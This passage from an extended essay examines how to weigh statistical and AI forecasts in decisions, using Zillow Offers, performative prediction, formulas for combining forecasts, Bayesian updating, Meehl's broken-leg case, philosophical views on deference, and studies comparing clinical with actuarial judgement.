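A risk score is at best an estimate of *p*₀. The user still has to find out how far the action would reduce it.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because she already knows that an umbrella will keep her dry. Someone facing a drought and deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect weather forecast wouldn't show.

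Kleinberg and co-authors argued that many policy problems resemble the decision to carry an umbrella. A hip replacement, for example, benefits the patient only after months of painful recovery. A patient who dies within those months endures the pain for almost no benefit, so a good forecast of mortality can identify some operations that aren't worth doing.

Many other uses of risk scores fall between the umbrella and the rain dance. One example is the hospital that books follow-up calls for patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. Suppose one group of very frail patients has a 40% risk, which a call reduces to 38%. Another group has a 20% risk, mostly because its patients are confused about new pills, and a call reduces it to 10%. A hundred calls prevent two readmissions in the first group and ten in the second. If the hospital ranks patients by risk, it will call the first group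 first, even if all its risk figures are correct.

The hospital could find this out by choosing at random which patients to call and comparing the results. Better prediction alone wouldn't reveal it. *Everything Is Prediction* acknowledges this, even though it treats prediction as the basic object of statistical inference. A predictive model estimates p(*y*|*x*), the chance of an outcome among people with certain characteristics, but a decision needs p(*y*|do(*x*)), the chance of that outcome if somebody intervenes. Getting from the first to the second takes an experiment or an assumption about causes.

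In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to identify those whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that one method produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

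The researchers could correct the asthma rule once they had seen it, but they worried more about similar patterns they hadn't seen. They couldn't inspect their most accurate model, a neural network, for such patterns, so they judged it too risky to use on patients and chose a less accurate model that they could read.

*From algorithms to action*, a paper on cancer care, explains that a predictive model forecasts outcomes on the assumption that doctors will go on making the same treatment decisions as before. Anyone who uses the forecast to change those decisions makes that assumption false.

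Some researchers doubt that problems divide neatly into those that need only a prediction, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and those that need knowledge of cause and effect, such as whether to hold a rain dance. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* criticises the framework of Kleinberg and co-authors for not explicitly covering the step from prediction to intervention. A school may correctly predict which pupils will drop out but have no effective way to keep them enrolled. The article also warns that randomised trials aren't a complete answer, because what works in one place may not work in another.

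### Zillow Offers

A forecast that is right on average can still lose its user money if somebody else chooses which cases the user gets. Commentators have explained the failure of Zillow Offers, an American home-buying service, this way, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed.

Since 2006 the property website company Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer's estimate of what a home is worth. In 2018 it began buying houses for cash, making light repairs and reselling them. At first, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, local estate agents proposed a price for each house, Zillow compared it with the software's figure, and a team in Seattle vetted the offer. The company later cut back this human work to make offers faster and more cheaply.

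In February 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would be its initial cash offer for a limited set of homes in more than 20 cities. Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) put the number of homes at over 500,000. When an owner accepted, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information about the house before paying.

Zillow's announcement gave the Zestimate's median error as 1.9%, but only for homes already on the market. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives 2.65% for those homes and 7.26% for homes not on the market. Half of the estimates for homes not on the market were therefore off by more than 7.26%, which is nearly $22,000 on a $300,000 house. To make a profit, Zillow also needed to know what a house would sell for weeks or months later.

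House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021. Zillow's forecasting models underestimated the rise, so its offers were too low to win as many houses as it wanted. Zillow raised its offers in the second quarter, according to an unnamed person familiar with the decision cited by Bloomberg Businessweek. A competitor, Redfin, had already started making more cautious offers. The Real Deal (2021), a property magazine, reported that Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, later said the company had decided it "needed to increase [its] acquisition pace". Inman (2021), a property news site, repeats an unnamed employee's claim that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60%.

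Zillow bought almost 10,000 homes in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second, and couldn't renovate them fast enough. The median time it held a house before selling it rose from about 50 days in March to 84 days in October.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. The division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, but that figure includes wages, interest and other running costs, and the division had already lost $320 million in 2020. The 2021 write-downs, which totalled $408 million, are a better measure of the pricing mistakes. Zillow lost about $25,000 before interest on each of the remaining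 houses as it sold them off, much less than it had expected (The Real Deal, 2022).

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company was closing its home-buying service because the unpredictability in forecasting house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". He added that expanding the service further would make the company's earnings too volatile.

Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* explains the loss differently, as a case of *adverse selection*. Sellers know things about their homes that the Zestimate doesn't capture, and the sellers who get the best deal are the most likely to accept, so Zillow tended to buy the houses it had overvalued most.

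Suppose, to use invented figures, that every house is worth $300,000 and a company's software offers either $285,000 or $315,000, with equal chance. The average offer is exactly right. But the owners know what their houses are worth, so they refuse $285,000 and accept $315,000, and the company loses $15,000 on every house it buys. Greater accuracy would reduce the loss but not remove it. If the software's errors were only $6,000 either way, the company would still lose $6,000 a house. The loss depends on the average error among the offers that owners accept, which a test of the software on all houses doesn't measure.

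Now suppose the company raises every offer by 7% to win more houses. It offers about $305,000 or $337,000, and the share of owners who accept doubles from 50% to 100%, but the average loss rises to $21,000. The higher acceptance rate is an early warning that the offers are too high, though a manager might welcome it as a sign of growth. Real owners are less well informed than the owners in this example, and some will take a lower price for a quick sale, which is why such a business can work.

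The 7% figure comes from a lawsuit by investors. They allege that purchasing managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the software's prices in a drive to catch up with competitors, according to court papers that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. No court had decided whether this was true. Zillow argued on appeal that it revealed its use of manual overlays only after the period the suit covers, which seems to concede that it used them. Its lawyers denied fraud, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. In October 2026 the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, as Corso (2026) reports in *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*.

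The public figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because a misjudged market and adverse selection would both leave Zillow with houses it had paid too much for. It would help to know the later sale prices of houses whose owners turned Zillow down. If those sold for more than Zillow had offered, while the houses it bought sold for less than it had paid, that would be a sign of adverse selection.

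If the investors are right about the overlays, Zillow's managers overrode the algorithm in the direction that their growth target favoured, so Zillow is also a poor example of a company that trusted its algorithm too much. Bloomberg Businessweek likewise blames the way Zillow used its tools more than the tools. Another start-up, Orchard, divided the work differently. Its software handled about 70% of the valuation process, and people stepped in for the rest or when there were too few comparable properties.

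### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a flood forecast has no effect on the river. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this effect on behaviour *performative prediction*. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites Zillow as an example because its published estimates directly affect house sale prices.

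A prediction about people can be performative, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts, if someone sees it or acts on it. This applies to many of the forecasts that companies and governments buy, because they buy them to act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performative prediction happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people, but that is too broad, since a score that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing.

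The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, thought economic forecasting could not work because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, recounts the reply of three later scholars that a forecaster can in principle allow for the response. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a jam if nobody expects one, and that each ten points on the published forecast put off enough drivers to cut the chance by six points. If *q* is the published forecast, the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6*q*. Publishing 80% would reduce the chance to 32%, but publishing 50% would be accurate because the chance would then be 50%. An accurate forecast always exists if a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

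Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, and efficient to compute, however the forecasts influence people. He also shows that they are often undesirable. Suppose depositors watch a published forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 2%, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 2% chance of failing. If the forecast is 95%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but publishing the second makes the bank far more likely to fail.

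The 2020 paper dealt with repeated retraining, in which each version of a model changes people's behaviour, which changes the data for the next version. If people respond weakly enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape, the process settles on a model that is the best one for the data it produces. Another model might still do better, because people would respond to it differently and so produce different data.

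In medicine, acting on a forecast can cause harm that the forecast's apparent accuracy hides. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of patients with a certain tumour will die within a year even with treatment. Doctors stop treating them, and 95% die. The model's record looks good, although five in every hundred patients died for lack of treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves, for a simplified setting, that this kind of harm is possible. It concludes that hospitals should mainly monitor how a model changes treatment and what happens to patients, with less emphasis on how well it predicts.

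Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme warned The Economist that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything has happened. A crackdown might prevent unrest that was coming or provoke unrest that was not, so what happens afterwards may be a misleading test of the forecast. Forecasts can also draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. When the International Organisation for Migration forecast how many people drought, floods and fighting would displace in Somalia, it published the results with less geographical detail than it had.

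A forecaster with power over the outcome can also make a forecast accurate by causing what it predicts. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes the author Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

When someone buys a forecast privately and uses it for a small decision, their response usually has a negligible effect on the outcome being forecast. A ministry or a large bank needs to ask whether the probability already accounts for the institution's own response and everyone else's.

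### When a tool can make the whole decision

A company could fill these gaps without having a person judge each case. It could write its costs into the software, run trials to measure what its actions achieve, correct its offers for adverse selection, and let the software act.

For some decisions, it is sensible to let software act on a forecast. Suppose a supermarket bakery loses 60p on every loaf it fails to sell and makes 90p on every loaf it sells. If *p* is the chance of selling another loaf, that loaf is worth baking when *p* × 90 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 60, which means when the chance is above 40%. Software can apply that rule every night. The bakery makes the same decision hundreds of times a year, sees the results within a day, and has costs that seldom change. A manager who reconsidered every order would probably add little, except when she knew about something unusual, such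 as a street party. The sales data are still incomplete, because the tills don't record customers who leave without bread after it has sold out.

The most accurate forecasting model may not be the best one for making decisions. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) works out the conditions under which a predictive model leads to the best decisions in problems where each action affects the situation that follows. These conditions differ from those for accuracy. Building a model directly from them can be impractical for complicated systems, so the paper suggests fitting a model to data as usual and then adjusting it to better serve the decision's objective.

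The objection therefore succeeds for decisions like the bakery's. The forecast still leaves out the costs, but the tool as a whole includes them and outputs a recommendation. Premise 1 then gives the manager no reason to treat that recommendation as just one input. Her reason would have to be outside information, as in premise 2, or a responsibility that she can't hand over.

Decisions about people are much harder to automate well. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan criticise systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and decide how to treat them accordingly. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential examples, including COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that seven objections apply to all eight.

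Two of the seven are problems already seen in the pneumonia and traffic examples. Predicting an outcome isn't the same as knowing which intervention would improve it, and people change their behaviour in response to the system. The other five are more specific to institutions that judge individuals. The model often predicts a proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes. The population may differ from the one in the training data. People's futures are hard to predict. Performance differs between social groups in ways that developers can't easily fix. And the people being judged often can't contest the result.

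Wang and co-authors conclude that redesigning the systems wouldn't easily remove these faults, and that developers should have to justify using them. This seems right for bail. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended, so it can measure outcomes only for the people it released. There is also no agreed value for a month of an innocent person's liberty, and whoever writes one into the software makes a political judgement that defendants may never see. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions that would expose such problems, covering whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

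But these objections don't show that a person would decide better. A judge who refuses bail is also making a prediction, which is why economists have compared judges with an algorithm. She doesn't find out what the people she detained would have done either. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* warns that predictions about people's lives may be inaccurate whether humans or algorithms make them. If neither can predict well, an institution may do better to stop choosing people by prediction. A housing department that can't tell which tenants will lose their homes could offer help to everyone who is two months behind with the rent.

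## How much weight a forecast should get

The accuracy argument's third premise is that users can give roughly the right weight to the forecast and to what they know themselves. An ideal user would know how large the model's errors usually are, how large her own are, and how often she and the model err in the same direction. She could then calculate the right weight. Real users know less, but the calculation is a good guide to what they should try to find out.

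### Combining two estimates

Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales of 300 coats in November. The shop's buyer, who hasn't seen that figure, expects 330. Both forecasters are *unbiased*, meaning their errors average out to zero over time. The standard deviation of their errors, which is roughly the size of a typical error, is 10 coats for the software and 20 for the buyer.

Let *m* be the model's error spread, *h* the human's, and *w* the weight on the model, which leaves 1 − *w* for the human. The *error correlation*, *r*, measures how far the two err together. It is 0 if the buyer's error in a given month says nothing about the software's, and 1 if the errors always rise and fall in step. The average squared error of the combined estimate is:

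*w*²*m*² + (1 − *w*)²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rmh*

The first two terms are each forecaster's own errors, shrunk by the weight. The last is the penalty for making the same mistakes. Calculus gives the weight that makes the total smallest:

*w* = (*h*² − *rmh*) / (*m*² + *h*² − 2*rmh*)

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university lecture notes, derives this formula for a company with one sales forecast from a statistical model and another from its regional managers. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Reid and, separately, Bates and Granger with the first general method for combining forecasts optimally, which they published in the late 1960s.

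A forecaster's weight grows with the other forecaster's squared error, less an allowance for the errors they share. If the errors are unrelated, the software gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.8, and the best estimate is 306 coats. The software is twice as accurate as the buyer but gets four times her weight, because the formula squares the errors. The combined forecast's errors have a spread of about 8.9, compared with 10 for the software alone. Adding a judge who is clearly less accurate than the model can still improve the forecast, because some of her errors cancel some of the model's.

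Now suppose that both forecasts rely on last November's sales, so that a warm autumn makes both wrong, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The software's weight becomes 300/300, or 1, so the buyer's estimate adds nothing even though she is as accurate as before.

| Error correlation | Weight on the model | Weight on the human | Spread of the combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
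| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 8.9 |

The weight is negative at a correlation of 0.8 because a buyer like this tends to make the same mistakes as the software, only larger. If her forecast is above the software's, the software's is probably too high as well, so the best estimate is below both, at 290. A real shop would need a very long record to justify using a negative weight.

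The buyer's independence can matter as much as her skill. A buyer whose errors have a spread of 40 and no correlation with the software's would reduce the combined error to 9.7, as would a buyer whose errors have a spread of 20 and a correlation of 0.25. A poor judge who talks to customers may be as useful as a better one who reads the same sales reports as the software.

The weight can also describe how far a person changes their mind. *Weight of advice* is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves. A buyer who first estimates 330 coats, sees a forecast of 300 and settles on 306 has moved 24 of the 30 coats, a weight of 0.8. Experiments measure how far people actually move. Comparing that with the ideal weight makes sense only if the buyer made her estimate before she saw the forecast, since a buyer who has already seen 300 will probably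 not say 330.

### When the best weight is unknown

Someone has to estimate *m*, *h* and *r* from past cases. The lecture notes describe a shortcut: take the gap between the two forecasts each month and find the share of it that best accounts for what was sold. A slightly fuller version also corrects for bias, so a sales manager who always forecasts 30 coats too many can be very useful once the shop subtracts the 30.

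Weights estimated in this way often do worse than a simple average, although in theory they should do better. The economist Graham Elliott calls this long-standing result a basic puzzle in forecasting and adds that Bates and Granger had noticed it in 1969. One reason is that a short record gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the shop has 20 months of data and calculates a correlation of 0.25, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The buyer should get a good deal of weight if the true figure is at the bottom of that range and none if it is at the top. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that makes many of the poorly performing optimal combinations competitive again, so the puzzle may be partly solvable.

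A simple average works well when the forecasters are about equally accurate. If they are exactly equal, equal weights are best whatever the correlation. In the coat example, if the errors are unrelated, a simple average gives a spread of 11.2, which is worse than the 10 from ignoring the buyer, while any weight on the software between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as ignoring her. If the correlation is really 0.5, a weight of 0.9 raises the error only from 10 to about 10.1. A user who knows that the model is clearly better can therefore pick a round number such as 0.9 and lose little accuracy.

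### Updating a probability

Often the user has a new fact to add to the forecast but no estimate of her own. Suppose a service gives a 30% chance that dockworkers will strike next month. An importer then learns that the dockworkers' union has booked a hall for a mass meeting, and judges that a booking is four times as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. The forecast's odds are 30 to 70. Multiplying the first number by four gives 120 to 70, or a probability of 120/190, about 63%.

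This is *Bayes' rule*, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence. The importer only needs to judge how much more often unions book halls before strikes than at other times. She can take the overall chance of a strike from the service, which probably estimates it better than she would.

The calculation is right only if the forecast didn't already account for the booking. Suppose the local paper reported the booking and the service's software used that report. The forecast would have been about 10% without the booking, which raised it to 30%. An importer who then raises the forecast to 63% has counted the booking twice.

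In an intermediate case, the forecast leaves out the booking but already accounts for the union having balloted its members. After a ballot, unions may book halls whether or not they end up striking, so the booking might be only one and a half times as likely if a strike is coming as if one isn't. The right answer is then about 39%. The size of the adjustment depends on how surprising the fact would be to someone who already knew everything in the forecast.

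It can be hard to tell which facts a forecast already reflects. A list of sources helps, such as the 212 that FutureSearch attached to its answer about colds. But a fact missing from the list may still have influenced the forecast indirectly, for example through a fall in a shipping company's share price. With a system based on a language model, a user can also repeat the question with the fact included, as the philosopher Benjamin Lange suggests. If the probability doesn't change, the system may already have taken the fact into account, or it may have given it little weight. If the probability does change, the user should check that adding an irrelevant fact doesn't change it too.

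Averaging two probabilities can waste evidence when they are based on different information. Suppose dock strikes happen in 10% of months. An automated forecasting service raises its estimate for next month to 30% because of the news, and an importer's agent at the port raises his to 30% because of what the dockers tell him. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by nearly four, and together they raise the probability to about 62%. The average is still 30%, which would be right only if both estimates were based on the same evidence.

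### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overriding a statistical forecast comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly favored statistical methods. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs, because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it.

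When Meehl wrote, many psychologists doubted that group statistics applied to individuals. He quotes Gordon Allport, who thought it a fatal mistake to reason that because 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. But 80% is the best estimate available unless somebody knows something more about this delinquent. In that case Allport has a point, and the question is how far the additional fact should move the estimate.

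The odds that the professor will go out start at nine to one. A fact lowers them below even only if it is more than nine times as likely on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily exceeds that ratio, so it changes the estimate a great deal. A yawn at lunch might be one and a half times as likely, which would lower the probability that he goes out from 90% to 86%.

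The professor's broken leg is also easy to verify, its effect is obvious without any theory of his character, and it is rare enough to explain why the formula omits it. A manager's feeling that a borrower "isn't the type" to default has none of these advantages.

Overrides based on weaker evidence can quickly undo the benefit of the good ones. Suppose a colleague overrides the formula on 20 evenings, each with a 90% forecast. On two of them, she knows the professor has a broken leg. On the other 18, she has only a hunch that carries no information. She corrects two mistakes, but on the 18 evenings she can expect to be wrong about 16 times, where the formula would have been wrong about twice. Overall, she can expect about 12 more errors than if she had always followed the formula. For her to come out ahead, the professor would need to have a broken leg on at least nine of the 20 evenings.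 Field records can show how often people's overrides are that good.

Smaller facts can rightly change a decision when the forecast is close to the threshold for acting. If the formula had given 55%, the yawn would have lowered it to about 45%. Such overrides are easier to justify but matter less, because the two choices are nearly equally good.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have a more basic disagreement, about whether a person who recognises a better judge should go on weighing her own reasons at all.

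Joseph Raz held that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, which she remembers but stops counting. He was writing about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later applied his view to belief. Lackey (2018), who rejects the view, calls Raz's case for it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. In this argument, someone who is wrong more often than an authority makes up her own mind, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. She is wrong as often as the authority in the cases where she ends up agreeing with it, but at her own, higher rate where she still disagrees, so she would do better to follow the authority every time.

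Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to always choose green, which makes them right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, as if they could tell which flashes would be red, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Another strong argument for the replacement view is that the person weighing the advice may do it poorly. Lackey concedes that someone bad at recognising sexist remarks would use the same faulty beliefs to weigh a reliable colleague's opinion. Similarly, a manager who badly wants a project to go ahead may let that desire affect how seriously he takes a pessimistic forecast of its costs.

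Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* gives a different reason for replacement. An authority usually forms a belief by evaluating the layperson's own evidence better than she did. If so, adding her evidence to the authority's conclusion would count that evidence twice, as the importer did with the hall booking.

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence that a person adds to everything else she knows. She objects that people who let an expert's opinion replace their own judgement can't reject an absurd claim from a trusted source, such as a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour, which is Zagzebski's own example. She also objects that people raised in a closed and irrational group would be entitled to let its leaders think for them. Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, adds the danger of experts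 who exploit people's trust in them. Zillow created a mild commercial version of this problem when it used its own estimate of a home's value as its offer to buy the home, because an owner who let the estimate replace her judgement would have let the buyer set the price.

Grundmann responds to the worry about absurd claims in *Preemptive Authority*. He argues that an authority displaces only the layperson's reasons within the subject, so the layperson can still use general ones, such as logic. Someone who knows nothing about rivers can reject a service that gives a 20% chance of flooding by Saturday and 15% by Sunday, because any flood by Saturday is also a flood by Sunday. He also warns that true claims can seem absurd. If somebody adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, the rope will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which almost nobody expects.

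The two sides disagree less about forecasts than they seem to. Raz's argument assumes that there is "no other relevant information available". The coat buyer with a correlation of 0.5 meets that condition, and the formula gives her own judgement no weight, but the café owner doesn't meet it because she has seen the gap in the flood wall. Grundmann also assumes that an expert has normally considered all the relevant evidence that the layperson has, which is often false of a model that works from a fixed list of variables. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) allows for such extra evidence by defining complete deference as, roughly, believing what the adviser would believe if given one's extra evidence. On that definition, the café owner can defer entirely to the flood model and still not accept its forecast of 20%. She should consider what it would forecast if its inputs included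 the gap in the wall.

Treating a forecast as evidence is more general than letting it replace the user's own judgement, because users can still give their own reasons no weight when those reasons add nothing to the forecast. But replacement is often the better rule for users who can't tell whether their reasons add anything.

### Deference to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies both views to AI systems that reliably outperform human experts in some field. He thinks the case for replacement is at first sight stronger for these systems than for people, because the systems don't get tired and can improve faster, but that the objections are stronger too. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already allowed for what they know. It gives no sign of doubt in cases it can't handle reliably. A doctor who drops her own reasoning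 in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to work with.

Lange concludes that AI output should add to a person's reasons. But he tells users to defer unless the question is outside the field where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. This is closer to replacing the user's reasons than he suggests, since she simply follows the system when none of the four exceptions applies. When one does, she learns that she should reconsider, but not how much less to rely on the system. He accepts that few current systems would justify this kind of deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

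He also supports his view by arguing that people who keep reasoning for themselves keep their skills. This may be a good reason for a hospital to have doctors practise without the software, but it can't justify giving today's forecast less weight, because it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

### The user who cannot say why she disagrees

Suppose a ward nurse sees a predicted 20% risk that a patient will deteriorate overnight. She feels sure the risk is higher but can't say why.

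On the replacement view, she should set the feeling aside. Grundmann treats a strong impression that a claim is false as a fact about the person's psychology, which may or may not rest on reasons. Lange's rule leads to much the same conclusion, because she can't point to anything the model plausibly missed. The best objection is that she may have noticed something she can't put into words, such as the colour of the patient's skin. If so, ignoring the feeling would waste information the model lacks.

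This nurse's record could settle whether her feelings are informative, though neither argument can. Suppose the model is well calibrated, and she notes each time she has this feeling about a 20% forecast, before she knows the outcome. If 8 of 40 such patients deteriorate, that is the 20% the model forecast, so her feeling adds no information. If 20 of the 40 deteriorate, she should treat the feeling as evidence that is four times as likely when a patient is about to deteriorate as when one isn't, and move from 20% to 50%, even though she can't explain the feeling.

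Without such a record, the model's 20% is probably the better figure to use. But her feeling may still be a good reason to check the patient again in an hour, which takes little effort and could reveal a fact that she can name.

### What a user needs to know

The weight given to a forecast matters only if it could move the estimate across the action threshold. The printer should hire a flood barrier if the chance of a flood is above 12.5%. If the forecast is 20% and his own estimate is 40%, the weight makes no difference. If his own estimate is 5%, he needs to know only whether the forecast deserves more than half the weight. The exception is that two figures below the threshold can combine to exceed it if they rest on separate evidence, like the two 30% forecasts of a strike that together made 62%.

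When the weight matters, the most useful thing to know is how accurate the tool and the user have each been on similar questions. A single accuracy figure for the tool can mislead. For example, Zillow's typical error was 2.65% for listed homes but 7.26% for unlisted ones. If a local estate agent's typical error is 5% for both, and the agent's errors are unrelated to Zillow's, then Zillow's estimate should get a weight of about 0.78 for a listed house and 0.32 for an unlisted one. Most users would find their own track record harder to establish than the tool's, because they have never written their estimates down.

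The user also needs to know how much the forecast's information overlaps with their own. This overlap determines the correlation in the formula for estimates and the strength of new evidence in Bayes' rule. A supplier could help a great deal by publishing a plain list of what its model takes into account and when the data were last updated. For example, a river model last updated on Wednesday doesn't account for a wall that came down on Friday.

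The last factor is the *uncertainty* of the particular forecast. For a quantity such as coat sales, a good tool gives a range that widens in unusual months, and the forecast should get less weight as the range widens. A probability has no such range, and a user with nothing to add should act the same way today on any two forecasts of 20%. But new evidence may change those forecasts by very different amounts. Another flood would raise a forecast based on 20 floods in 100 similar weekends to about 21%, but it would raise one based on one flood in five weekends to 33%.

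### When there is no track record

Some forecasts have no track record because the tool is new, the event is rare or nobody will ever know the right answer. A user can start a record by saving each forecast next to her own earlier estimate. The record becomes useful within a few months for weekly sales, but takes years for elections and wars. A supplier's tests on past events are only a partial substitute, since a language model's training data may include the outcomes.

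Another approach is to test whether the tool gives stable answers. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) does this for language models that choose between two options. The method is to repeat the question, reorder or reword it, then try narrower and broader versions. For example, if a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students, a tester might ask it the same question about engineering students and about high-school pupils. If the answer changes when only the wording does, then by this method the user has no basis for relying on it. If the answer changes for a narrower group, the user has to find out which group her case belongs to.

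Seven models each answered 100 everyday questions. The number of answers that failed the basic tests of repetition and rewording ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for testing. Two of them reported 100% confidence in their answer about which size of concert a musician should prefer, then failed both basic tests. For six of the seven models, answers tended to pass more of the tests on questions where people agreed.

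However, people can agree on an answer, or a model can repeat it consistently, without it being true. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model could pass every test by always giving the same answer. The tests can therefore show that an answer deserves little weight, but not that it deserves a lot. Vardi and Sedoc haven't yet extended the method to probabilities, but a user could try something similar by asking separately for the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, so if the answers are 20% and 60%, neither deserves much trust.

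An organisation can also avoid choosing a weight by having a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that this procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice, across ten datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

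The procedure is in effect a majority vote with two human votes and one machine vote. This fixes the AI's weight without anyone having to estimate it, but the weight can be badly wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, the vote beats the AI alone only if each person is right more than two-thirds of the time. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, the procedure did worse than some versions of AI advice that came with explanations. Someone who has no track record for the tool needs at least some reason to think the people are good at the task before using the procedure.

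## Whether human judgement improves on the model

The accuracy argument's second premise is that users have relevant information that the model lacks. If they do and they use it well, departing from a forecast should give better results than following it. Researchers have tested this in factories, hiring offices and courts, and people have mostly done badly. The case against human judgement began with psychology studies that compared experts with simple formulas.

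### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that contains the broken-leg case, Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts and form a judgement, which Meehl called clinical prediction, or a clerk can put them into a fixed formula, which gives the same answer whoever applies it. By then, about 20 studies had compared the two methods on questions such as which students would do well on a course and which prisoners would break parole. In every study, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts.

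Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, counted nearly 100 studies, with much the same result. One of their examples resembles using a forecasting tool. In it, 29 clinicians read the results of a personality test and judged which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added the scores on three of the test's scales and subtracted the scores on two others was right 70% of the time. The clinicians improved when they could see the rule's classification and depart from it, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

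The other example concerned progressive brain damage. A rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians working from the same test results classified 58% correctly, which rose to 75% when they could see the rule's answer. They still did worse than the rule because they sometimes departed from it.

The largest count, in Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covers 136 studies. The formula did better in 64, the experts did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common. Grove, Zald and colleagues then pooled the results in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better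 in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

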